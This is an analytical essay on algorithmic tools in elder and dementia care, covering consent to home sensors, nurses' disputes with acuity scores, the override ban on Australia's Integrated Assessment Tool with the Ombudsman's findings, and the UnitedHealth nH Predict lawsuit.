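*Ethical considerations in design and implementation of home-based smart care for dementia* (Hine, Nilforooshan and Barnaghi, 2022) describes an English system for people with dementia living at home. Its alerts go to a clinical team, who assess them and decide what to do. If the system detects a possible urine infection, the team suggests a visit to the doctor, and nobody gets antibiotics automatically. A service based on the system reached more than 600 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hine and colleagues come partly from the institutions that developed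 the system. They describe its design but did not test whether the people monitored felt freer.

### Consent that people can forget giving

Mrs Pryce might understand the sensor and agree to it on Monday, but have no idea what it is on Thursday. The English project presumed at the start that each person had capacity, as the Mental Capacity Act requires, and asked them to name an informal carer who could help. Hine and colleagues think it may then be appropriate to assume that consent continues unless the person seems to object. If the person has trouble with tasks they have to carry out, that would be one sign that monitoring should perhaps stop.

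A passive sensor requires nothing of Mrs Pryce, so she has no task to refuse. Designers make sensors unobtrusive so that people don't feel watched, but this also removes the reminder that would let someone object. Hine and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. It has no complete solution, but a home could at least show Mrs Pryce the device from time to time and ask her again, at an hour when she is usually alert.

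*Distant Presence* (2026) cites an interview study in which people with dementia were seldom aware of the monitoring technology, while their relatives thought it made life easier and safer. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* (2025), a review, quotes research in which people who forgot why they were being monitored could become anxious and disable or destroy the equipment. A resident who pulls a sensor off the wall may be withdrawing her consent, or she may be alarmed by a blinking object she doesn't recognise. Staff can find out which only by talking to her, and putting the sensor back without doing so ignores both possibilities.

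Residents without memory loss can also struggle to understand the devices in their rooms. The Austrian team interviewed nobody with dementia, yet one resident could not say what her device was for. Another saw hers blinking at night and wondered why it was so "nervous" when she wasn't doing anything. A third considered throwing a ball to see whether it would react. Both homes offered training to staff but not to residents, and the sensor's design made it hard for residents to recognise. These residents were curious and able to learn, so a ten-minute explanation might have helped them a lot.

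*Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* describes three Swedish homes with about 50 residents, most of whom had cognitive impairment. Forty-four had cameras in their rooms, installed after the homes obtained written consent. That is a high rate of agreement, but the researchers studied the cameras mainly from the staff's perspective. A signed consent form doesn't show what a resident understood six months later, or whether anyone had offered an attractive alternative.

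Crowther and McGregor say that consent should include accessible information about the risks as well as the benefits, a non-technological alternative, and the right to change one's mind without any adverse effect on care. This is a demanding standard for a home with two staff on at night. Mrs Pryce has a poor choice if her only alternatives to the sensor are hourly visits that wake her or no checks at all.

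They also want people to have support in deciding when they are said to lack capacity, instead of having someone else decide for them. This goes further than English law, which allows a best-interests decision about the sensor if support fails.

Consent to one use of a sensor shouldn't count as consent to every later use. Mrs Pryce may have agreed that it could call someone if she fell, but that doesn't mean she agreed to let it count her trips to the toilet for a score that would close the garden. The Dutch professionals' first condition would help. They wanted staff and clients to agree on a goal before collecting data, and to revisit the decision as needs and values changed. One nurse preferred to look closely at a particular problem, such as what happens just before someone falls, rather than watch people all day.

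### Nurses who disagree with the score

Organisations with an interest in the results ran the largest staff surveys, which cover American nurses, mainly in hospitals. National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, collected more than 2,300 responses between January and March 2024. Half of the respondents said their employer used software to measure patients' acuity, meaning how ill or fragile they are, and to predict how many hours of nursing they would need. Of these nurses, 69% said their own assessments did not match the software's.

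The union also asked whether nurses could change what the software produced. Where devices used images and sound to assess things like pain and wounds, 29% said they could not change the result. Where software scored patients' likely outcomes, risk of complications or progress towards discharge, 40% said they could not change the score.

This doesn't show how many nurses had to follow a score they thought was wrong. A nurse who can't change a "high risk" score may still be free to walk with the patient. She has less freedom if the score determines how many nurses are on the ward, because disagreeing with it doesn't add staff. Assessors in Australia's home-care system faced a similar limit, but over funding rather than staffing.

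Disagreement also doesn't prove that the software is wrong. Nurses on a short-staffed ward have a reason to rate patients as needing more care, and their employers have a reason to prefer the lower figure. But the union describes a plausible way for acuity scores to fail. The software relies on nurses' notes, and nurses fall behind on them during busy shifts. The software then underestimates how much care patients need, the ward gets too few nurses, and those nurses fall further behind on their notes. A hospital could check for this by recalculating the scores once the notes were up to date.

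The union was campaigning for a pause on AI in health care, and its announcement does not give a response rate or explain how it recruited respondents. People angry about the software may have been more likely to reply. The results are good evidence that many nurses have this problem, but the percentages may not hold for American nurses generally, and they are even weaker evidence about care homes.

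Some commentators have overstated the survey figures. Nogueira and Gleason, in *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, write that most nurses in the union's survey can't override the algorithm. The union's own figures are 29% and 40%, and each applies only to workplaces with that kind of tool. Nogueira and Gleason also write that 61% of nurses in another survey can't trust AI's suggestions. In that survey, which the consultancy McKinsey and the American Nurses Foundation conducted with 7,200 nurses in 2024, 61% named trust in accuracy as a concern, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses' top 10 AI concerns*, but nurses with that concern may still find a tool useful.

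McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, based on a later survey, puts the share of nurses naming trust in accuracy as a concern at 33%, down from 61%. The fall may come from a change in how McKinsey counted the answers rather than a drop in nurses' doubts. McKinsey ranks data privacy third among the concerns at 16% and lack of knowledge sixth at 22%, so these percentages can't all measure the same thing.

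In McKinsey's later survey of 521 nurses, conducted in February and March 2026, more than 80% thought that AI could improve patient care at least somewhat, although 23% didn't use it. McKinsey says the sample is not meant to be fully representative. It also sells advice on the kind of reorganisation that the article recommends. The union and McKinsey have opposite interests, but both found many nurses worried about accuracy. McKinsey's published results don't show whether nurses can change a score.

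Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) reports that Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was caring for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when software warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The charge nurse told Hart to give fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, realised her kidneys might not cope with the fluid, and refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug instead.

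The alert was treated as an order before anyone examined the woman, much as a falls score can be treated as an instruction about walking. Hart knew enough to object and had the courage to do so, but the treatment changed only because a doctor was close enough to hear. The hospital declined to comment on the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it. One account can't show how often such arguments happen or how often the nurse is wrong.

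Some nurses have sought advance agreement that they will have the final say when they disagree with the software. Hwang, writing in National Nurses United's magazine, describes a union agreement that lets a registered nurse make the final decision about how many hours of care a patient needs. A nurse quoted there expects that staff will still have to push back when they disagree with the software. Nurses who fear a manager's reaction could at least cite the agreement when they do.

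### How rarely anyone asks residents

Much of what this research reports about residents' views comes from other people. Van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues reviewed 31 studies, 20 of which covered residents' views. Of those 20, 17 relied wholly or partly on what others, most often nursing staff, said about residents, and only three relied on residents alone.

The people who speak for residents have interests of their own. Staff who report that residents have calmer nights with sensors may be right, since they see the residents every night, but the sensors also save them a round of the corridor. A nurse may also record a calm night when a resident was lying awake, wondering why the sensor was blinking.

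Few residents have been interviewed, and their views only partly match the professionals' fears. The Dutch professionals talked about privacy, stigma and lost autonomy, whereas most of the eight American residents said that the monitoring was comforting or that they hardly thought about it. For the Austrian residents, the problem was often that nobody had told them what the device did. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that residents generally dislike being monitored.

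Eighteen people in four facilities are too few to settle the matter, though, and recruitment probably favoured contented residents. In Austria, nursing staff chose whom to interview, based on residents' health and how they were that day. The American residents had agreed to live with the equipment as part of a study. Both groups were also talking about devices meant to summon help, so we can't infer from their answers how they would feel about a score that kept them indoors.

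It can also be hard to interpret what residents say. One American resident, Stacy, first said she didn't like the system "because it has no heart. It's always looking at you." When the interviewer asked her to explain, she shrugged and said it was there for a good reason and let people live at home without danger. Johnson and colleagues take this as a shift from discomfort to practical acceptance. They may be right, but Stacy depended on the facility for her care and may have thought the interviewer wanted a more positive answer.

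Dementia makes such interviews harder but doesn't rule them out. Johnson and colleagues waited for moments when participants were alert, spoke to them face to face in simple terms, and stopped if they became distressed. Asked about monitoring, one woman with dementia told a long story about catching her foot in her walker and calling for help, which conveyed quite well why she wanted someone to know where she was. In *Stakeholder's experiences of living and caring in technology-rich supported living environments* (Daly-Lynn, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), peer researchers interviewed 22 people with dementia in supported housing.

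People with dementia can also object clearly to a technology. In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* (2025), a man called Mr Schwarz was asked about cameras that recognise emotions. He said that feeling watched was "not right" and that a camera following him would make him want to go somewhere else.

Researchers could observe residents who can no longer manage an interview. For example, if a resident tries the handle of the garden door at three o'clock every afternoon, an observer can record it. Counting those attempts before and after the home introduces a falls score would give some evidence of what the resident had lost as a result.

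## A public inquiry into Australia's home-care algorithm

Older Australians who need help at home with showering, cooking or cleaning can apply to Support at Home, a government program that pays for much of this care. An algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire, calculates each applicant's funding level. Assessors have been unable to change the result since the program began on 1 November 2025. Remedies that help staff notice wrong advice do little for an assessor who already thinks the result is wrong but cannot replace it.

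### From an interview to a funding level

Suppose Mr Costa, who is 81 and lives alone in Adelaide, applies for home care because he has begun to struggle with stairs and buttons. An assessor visits or phones him. Officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that a complex assessment could take up to three hours and that assessors did about 24% of assessments by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

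The assessor enters his answers in the IAT, and can add results from any of 11 established clinical tests. The algorithm then considers his needs at three levels. Officials described them in staff notes that appear in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers that the department disclosed under freedom-of-information law:

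1. What Mr Costa can do for himself.
2. How well his needs are being met at the moment.
3. "Compounding factors" that make his situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and similar help.

The algorithm may assign him to one of eight Support at Home levels or to a separate home-support program, or classify him as ineligible for ongoing help. Another algorithm assigns him a priority category, which affects how soon he gets a place.

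The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. The first two levels appear in the Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force. The third level uses regression equations, which give each factor a statistical weight, but the Rules omit these equations. The IAT is therefore much closer to a points table than to a neural network, and anyone with all the formulas could work out Mr Costa's result by hand.

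The assessor can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm doesn't use them. If a neighbour who cooks for Mr Costa every evening is about to move away, the assessor can write that down, but the algorithm will treat his need for meals as met unless a scored question also covers it. Julia Atkinson, a departmental official, told the senators that the notes help the assessor write a support plan once the funding level is known. Mr Costa can help decide whether to spend his funding on cleaning or physiotherapy, but neither he nor the assessor decides the amount.

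He may then have to wait. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported that on 31 March 2026, 98,606 people were waiting for an assessment and 100,191 for an ongoing package at their approved level. The algorithm did not create this queue, since the Audit Office had counted about 113,150 people awaiting assessment in October 2025, before the override ban. But when the queue is long, the automated priority category matters nearly as much as the funding level.

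### How assessors lost the override

The department began developing the IAT in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors used the tool to interview actors playing older people. Atkinson told the Senate that those assessors could override the results.

A three-month live trial that began in April 2023 produced 22,002 assessments of real applicants. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data for the department. Its review, which is among the disclosed papers, mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding assessments without determining funding directly. The reviewers thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before using it to determine funding. Their scope did not include whether it would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker".

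Accounts differ on when the government decided to remove that role. The Medical Republic reports that the Senate heard it was in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, though the official Greg Pugh would say only that the decision was "made by government". *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, also in The Medical Republic, dates the department's explicit ban on changing results to between May and November 2025. Both accounts could be right if ministers made the decision well before the department told assessors. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance had promised assessors an override.

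The disclosed emails cover the last few weeks before the change. On 14 October 2025, officials circulated "dot points on override". By 31 October, they had a new edition of the assessors' manual, which limited overrides to residential care and short-term pathways such as end-of-life care. For ongoing home support, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessment organisations in its talking points that the result "must be accepted by the assessor". It said this was because section 81-10 of the Rules prescribes the criteria for each level so strictly that nobody can recommend or approve a different level.

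Officials also drafted answers to questions they expected. One began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", followed by a question about how anyone would know the algorithm was right. In their draft answer, officials cited the 22,000 assessments and the judgement assessors use when filling in the IAT. Another question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The draft answer was no, although assessors could choose culturally appropriate tests.

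These papers show how officials explained and enforced the ban, but they reveal much less about why ministers wanted it, because the department blacked out its legal advice and much of the internal discussion.

It is also hard to say who now makes the decision. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* describes classification decisions for ongoing home support as automated, and lists priority decisions among those covered by its automation arrangements. But an assessment delegate still formally approves the outcome. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, Atkinson replied that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately represent the person. This check is useful because a wrong answer can produce a wrong level. However, the delegate only has authority over how Mr Costa is described,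 not how much help someone of that description should get.

### Complaints and individual cases

By April 2026, families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the tool, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reported the same month that assessors said the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement. Their testimony is good evidence that trained people disagree with some results, but it can't show how often they disagree or how often they are right.

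Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, quotes Adrian Morgan, general manager of the Queensland home-care company Flexi Care, as saying that 37% of the company's requests for a higher level failed when a client's needs had increased, and that this almost never happened before November 2025. Flexi Care posted the figure on LinkedIn, and providers have a financial interest in higher levels. The earlier rejection rate of near zero might also mean that the old process approved almost any request, which is roughly the department's criticism of it.

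There is stronger evidence of a systematic fault in the cases of people with motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses them, sometimes very quickly. In April 2026, MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) called for an examination of the algorithm itself. According to Liao, the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease on 3 June, after the IAT had repeatedly failed to recognise urgent cases. A plausible explanation is that the algorithm scores what people can do and what help they have now, whereas a clinician who knows the disease can foresee what they will need in three months. The new pathway should help people with this diagnosis, but people with other fast-moving illnesses could have the same problem.

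A Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, describes the reassessment of the petitioner's partner, who needs physiotherapy to keep walking because a brain tumour affects their balance and muscle strength. The partner was on level 3 of 4 under the old program, but after the reassessment the algorithm assigned level 3 of 8, which the petitioner calls "a fraction of the support". The partner lives on a pension of $900 a fortnight and cannot pay the difference, so they have to give up physiotherapy.

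This is a family's account, written for a campaign, and it does not include the answers the assessor entered. The assessor may have recorded something wrongly, or the formula may give too little weight to the effects of a tumour. A careful human assessor might have chosen the same level. If the account is accurate, though, it describes a false economy, because a person who stops walking will need far more care.

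People already receiving care moved to Support at Home without a reassessment, so they typically first encounter the algorithm after asking for more help. If some of those who ask end up with less, others may keep what they have rather than ask, and complaint counts would not include them.

### Why review results can't give an error rate

A person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao reports 989 such requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The first figure covers only about seven months, so the monthly rate has risen roughly tenfold. Part of the increase may come from publicity, and part from the ban itself, because an applicant who could once have persuaded the assessor now has to make a formal request.

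The share of decisions changed on review varies widely depending on which cases are counted. In April, officials told the Senate that they had finalised 181 reviews and changed 24 decisions, or 13%. By early June, they had finalised 606 reviews and varied or set aside 132 decisions, or 22%. But those 606 included 215 requests that had been withdrawn and 102 that had no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they either upheld or changed. The published categories add up to 541, which leaves 65 cases unexplained.

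None of these percentages is the algorithm's error rate, because the people who ask for a review are not a random sample of those assessed. Suppose the algorithm assesses 1,000 people and gives 850 the right level, 100 too little and 50 too much. Ten of the people given too little ask for a review, and so do seven who were given the right level but think they should get more. None of those given too much ask for one. If the reviewers judged every case correctly, they would change 10 of the 17 decisions, or 59%, although the algorithm was wrong only 15% of the time. If 400 people had been given too little and still only ten of them asked, reviewers would again change 59%, but the algorithm would have been wrong far more often.

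The small number of review requests isn't reassuring either. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up that pace, fewer than 1% of people assessed after November asked for a review. Someone with dementia and no family nearby is more likely to be badly served by a questionnaire and less likely to write to a department within 28 days. In March 2026, the minister insisted that complaints were minimal, according to Aged Care Insite. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate, says that relying on complaints puts an undue burden on older people, especially those who lack the confidence, support or capacity for a formal process, and that complaints come only after harm has occurred.

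Reviews may also miss the kind of mistake that critics care about most. The department stressed, in reply to complaints, that the algorithm relies on what assessors enter. The independent MP Monique Ryan answered that the input "might be right, but the algorithmic output can be entirely wrong". A reviewer can correct a wrong answer about whether Mr Costa can climb stairs. But if all the answers are right and the Rules give too little help for those answers, it is unclear whether a reviewer has any more freedom than the assessor had. The published outcomes don't separate cases with wrong answers from cases where right answers led to too little help.

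### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about government agencies and can make recommendations when an agency has acted unlawfully, unreasonably or unjustly. In September 2025, two months before the ban, the office published *What if the computer is wrong?*, a short report on why agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. In April 2026, it began investigating complaints about the IAT. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners supported the investigation and called human oversight essential to protect older people.

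According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results.

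The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had sent unlawful debt notices to people on welfare. The first was to give people affected by automated decisions plain-language explanations and a way to seek review, and to make the business rules and algorithms publicly available. The second was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

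Critics often compare the IAT to Robodebt. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has done so because assessors can't depart from the algorithm. The two are also similar in their secrecy and in the difficulty of challenging a result. But Robodebt calculated debts unlawfully, whereas the Aged Care Rules prescribe how to classify people for home support, so better compliance with the Rules wouldn't fix any unfair results from the IAT.

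The Ombudsman warned that without more transparency the IAT was a "technological black box", meaning that the public couldn't see its method. In an email of 19 October 2025, a departmental official had written that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", meaning that the method was simple enough for an expert to follow. That simplicity makes the secrecy harder to excuse, because the department could explain a result without the technical difficulty that developers of neural networks face. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but could not yet say whether outside experts could reproduce people's results from it.

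The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. MND Australia had worried in April that an inquiry into complaints would miss this question. The Ombudsman's findings are strong evidence that people could not properly understand or challenge their funding levels, but they do not show whether most of those levels were about right.

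The main recommendation was a law that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without agreeing to it and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

### The department's case

The department argues that the old system was unfair. Pugh told the Senate that human discretion often gave people with similar needs very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20% to 25% of home-care packages at level four, then the highest level, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Some places have older or sicker populations, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and assessors' discretion did little for anyone who received less help because of where they lived.

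Pugh also said that some people had received more money than they needed, and cited $4 billion in unspent funds under the old program. This is weaker evidence, because people can also leave money unspent when they can't find a provider.

The argument from a limited budget is better. Suppose a fund pays for 1,000 hours of care a week, ten for each of 100 people. If assessors use overrides to give 20 of them five extra hours each, those 100 hours are no longer available to ten people in the queue. Because assessors never meet the people who are waiting, they can be kind in every case and still contribute to an unfair system.

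The Inspector-General accepts that the IAT is meant to deliver consistency, but argues that it also rations care and limits spending. Rationing isn't necessarily wrong, since any program with a fixed budget has to do it. But it means that a funding level reflects both what a person needs and what the government will pay. An applicant who receives only a number can't tell the two apart, and may conclude that an expert system has found her less disabled than she thought.

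The department also defends itself by citing 22,000 live assessments from 2023 and the more than 200,000 from 2024–25 that it used to revise the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to Liao, it emerged at a separate Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. These statements can be reconciled, because the department had tested the questions and collected a lot of data, which is different from testing what happens to people when the algorithm's result is final.

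### Does consistency require a ban?

The algorithm assigns the same level to any two people with the same recorded answers, but people with the same needs may have different answers recorded. Over the phone, Mr Costa may insist that he manages fine, while an assessor who visits might notice that he has worn the same shirt all week because he struggles with the buttons. Even under the ban, results could therefore still vary between assessors because they enter different answers.

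The ban may even encourage such differences. Assessors still control the answers, and an assessor who thinks the levels are too low but cannot openly disagree may learn to score borderline answers as more severe. The department's data would then show a more disabled applicant, with no record of an override, and the department would use those data to refine the algorithm. It is unclear how many assessors do this, if any.

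The alternative is to allow overrides that assessors must record and others can check. The IAT already has most of what this would need. According to the department's notes, the software prompts assessors for a reason whenever they override a result, and officials planned to monitor overrides regularly from 1 November. They intended to use this monitoring to discourage overrides outside the permitted categories, through the department's contracts with assessment organisations, but the same records could also show where the algorithm goes wrong.

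Suppose the algorithm gives the right level to 900 of 1,000 people. Assessors override 60 results, correcting 40 wrong ones and replacing 20 right ones with wrong ones. The number of right levels rises to 920, and 940 people still have the level the algorithm gave them. If the assessors had corrected only 20 and made 40 wrong, the number would have fallen to 880. The department could find out which is happening by asking experienced assessors from another region to reassess a random sample of people, some with overrides and some without, before seeing the algorithm's level or any override. At present it has very little evidence. Officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome.

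The best objection to this proposal is that assessors would mostly use overrides to increase support. Few would tell someone like Mr Costa that the algorithm had been too generous, so costs would rise and the queue would lengthen. Articulate families might also get more overrides than people who live alone or speak little English. An audit could detect both problems by comparing overrides across regions and groups, but fixing them would be harder. The government could require a second signature or set aside a fixed sum for overrides, but if that sum ran out in May, someone assessed in June would be denied help that an identical applicant had received in April.

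Even so, these difficulties support limiting overrides more than banning them. It is reasonable to start from the algorithm's level and require assessors to justify any departure from it. Consistency does not justify keeping a level that the assessor, a second assessor and an auditor would all consider wrong. Overrides would also have to be safe for assessors to use. If the department treated every override as a problem with the contract, assessors would soon stop recording them, and the low number would look like evidence that the algorithm was working.

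### What may change in 2027

In mid-2026, the government made a partial concession by announcing an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding level does not seem to match a person's needs. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported on 2 July that critics were still angry. According to Liao, assessors can change the information entered into the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which represents people who use aged care, called the pathway "a sensible approach", but wanted independent advocates to take part, clearer routes of appeal, and some allowance for needs that change after the assessment. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

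How much this helps will depend on which cases count as exceptional. Mr Costa's stiff hands and the departure of his neighbour are common misfortunes in old age, so a route for rare and complicated cases could exclude him and leave him with the wrong level.

A bill from the opposition senator Anne Ruston would go further by letting qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result when their clinical judgement indicates it is wrong. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. HelloCare (2026) and Liao report that the bill would let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 seek a reassessment if they believe the result was wrong, which would help people who missed the 28-day deadline. The bill was before the Senate in July. According to the Change.org petition, the Senate has since passed it and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

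Both the bill and the Ombudsman's recommendation would return authority to assessors, not to older people. Mr Costa would get an explanation, and the assessor he meets would have the power to agree with him, but he would still have to convince her. The Inspector-General points to a wider gap in the Aged Care Act 2024. Its Statement of Rights includes older people's right to make their own decisions and control their services, but the statement places obligations only on providers. The government, which sets the funding rules, has a separate duty to design a person-centred system, but the Act specifies no consequences for failing to do so.

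The Senate's own inquiry covers more than the algorithm. Its terms of reference, set out in the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025), cover prices, co-payments, hospitals and remote areas, and do not mention the IAT by name. The committee was due to report on 24 November 2026.

The government has also announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priority categories, with a report due in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The review could answer the question the Ombudsman left open if it reassesses a random sample of people, including those who never complained, and follows some of them for several months. The follow-up is needed because a funding level that looks right at the interview may be far too low by the time a package arrives.

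## Court cases over algorithms that limit care

Australian rules forbid assessors from replacing the algorithm's funding level. In the United States, older patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, over a prediction that its staff were officially allowed to depart from. The plaintiffs allege that the company punished staff who did.

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Much of what people repeat about the case comes from allegations in the plaintiffs' complaint. UnitedHealth has admitted a few of them and denied most, and no court has yet made findings on how the company used the software.

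### A forecast of days in a nursing facility

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Lokken's family disagreed with the decision to stop coverage and paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

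Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to Medicare, the public insurance that covers most older Americans. These plans pay for care after a hospital stay, called post-acute care, which can include daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. The insurer can review the case before admission to the facility, which is called prior authorization, and again during the stay, so it can stop paying while a patient is still in rehabilitation.

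The software, nH Predict, comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. It then estimates how long the patient will need care and gives a target discharge date.

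UnitedHealth denies that paragraph of the complaint, but its own description of the output is similar. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) states that nH Predict estimates length of stay, likely physical improvement, the amount of therapy, the help needed at home and the chance of a return to hospital.

The inputs listed in the complaint don't include what the patient wants, so the forecast has the same gap that McDougall criticised in Watson's cancer rankings.

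The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used this forecast in place of doctors' judgement to decide when to stop paying. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not decide coverage. By its account, care coordinators, who are nurses, physiotherapists or other licensed professionals, can approve care and refer cases to a medical director when they can't tell whether care is necessary. It says only medical directors, who are doctors, can deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to the individual without relying on nH Predict. The company employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors for this work.

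Coordinators use the forecast to prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. UnitedHealth acknowledges that they also use it to help set the date of the next coverage review, though it says the coordinator's clinical judgement determines the schedule. A review can lead to the end of coverage. If the forecast is 14 days instead of 20, the coordinator may look at the case and send it to a medical director sooner. Even if the medical director then decided independently, the software would have influenced when that decision was made.

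### What a 1% target would do

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. It also alleges that the company told staff not to deviate from the forecast, and disciplined or dismissed those who did, even when patients needed more care. For the 1% target, the complaint cites reporting by the health news outlet STAT, while Potter dates the target to 2023 and attributes it to naviHealth's internal documents. UnitedHealth denies these allegations in a proposed answer filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026).

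If the target existed, it left very little room for judgement. One per cent of a 17-day forecast is about four hours, so a coordinator who approved one extra day would exceed the forecast by nearly 6%. It is unclear from the complaint whether the target applied to each stay or to an average. An average would be only slightly more flexible. Fifty patients with 17-day forecasts have 850 projected days in total, and 1% of that is 8.5 days. One man who needed nine more days because of an infected wound would use up the whole allowance. His coordinator could still approve them, but would then have a reason to be stricter with the next patient.

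A target like this can make a coordinator follow a forecast she doesn't believe. She may know that the man can't yet get out of bed safely, and have the formal power to approve another week. But if her manager asks every month why her patients stay longer than projected, and colleagues with worse figures have lost their jobs, she risks her own job by approving it.

The pressure could also affect a case before a doctor sees it. Coordinators either approve more days or refer the patient to a medical director. Under a tight target, they might refer more patients whose projected days had run out. Even if the doctors judged every case honestly, some patients would risk a denial they would not otherwise have faced. UnitedHealth's statement that only doctors deny coverage and the plaintiffs' allegation about targets could therefore both be true.

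Targets for length of stay can serve a reasonable purpose. Some people remain in a facility because nobody has ordered a stair rail for their home, and a target gives staff a reason to order it. But if the target is based only on days, a coordinator gets the same credit for discharging someone who can't climb stairs as for discharging someone whose rail is in place.

Records of how long patients stayed would give some evidence of whether staff felt bound by the forecast. If coordinators treated it as a rough guide, many stays should be shorter than forecast and many should be much longer. If they feared exceeding it, few stays should be longer. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because coordinators also schedule reviews with the forecast in mind, and those reviews can end stays. Records of pay and discipline would be more direct evidence, because they could show what happened to coordinators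 who approved stays longer than forecast.

### What the court has decided so far

The plaintiffs made seven claims. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), including insurance bad faith and unfair competition, because federal Medicare law overrides state law on those subjects. The two that survived were breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing that the law reads into contracts.

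The surviving claims rest on a statement in UnitedHealth's insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about customers' care. The court will therefore decide whether the company kept that promise, not whether nH Predict is accurate or whether UnitedHealth followed Medicare's rules on algorithmic denials. UnitedHealth could breach the contract by replacing the promised staff with a program, even an accurate one, but might not if those staff consulted a poor program and then overruled it.

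Patients must normally complete Medicare's appeals process before they sue, and none of these patients had. Tunheim excused them, partly because they alleged that UnitedHealth made the process futile. They say it issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the final stage so that no case could reach a court. At this point in a lawsuit, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true to decide whether the case can continue, so Tunheim did not find that UnitedHealth did these things.

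Tunheim also noted that UnitedHealth denied "any use of nH Predict". A year later, the company's lawyers explained in detail how coordinators used it. The company may originally have denied only that it used the tool to decide coverage, and the judge's one-line summary may have left out that limit.

The next dispute was over which documents UnitedHealth had to produce. In an *Order* dated 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to hand over material on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool, and documents on the savings it expected in post-acute care when it bought naviHealth.

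Elkins ordered the company to produce performance, pay and discipline records from November 2017 onward for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. These records could confirm or undermine the allegation about the 1% target. Because they begin before naviHealth started this work for UnitedHealth in July 2019, the plaintiffs can compare how the company treated staff before and after.

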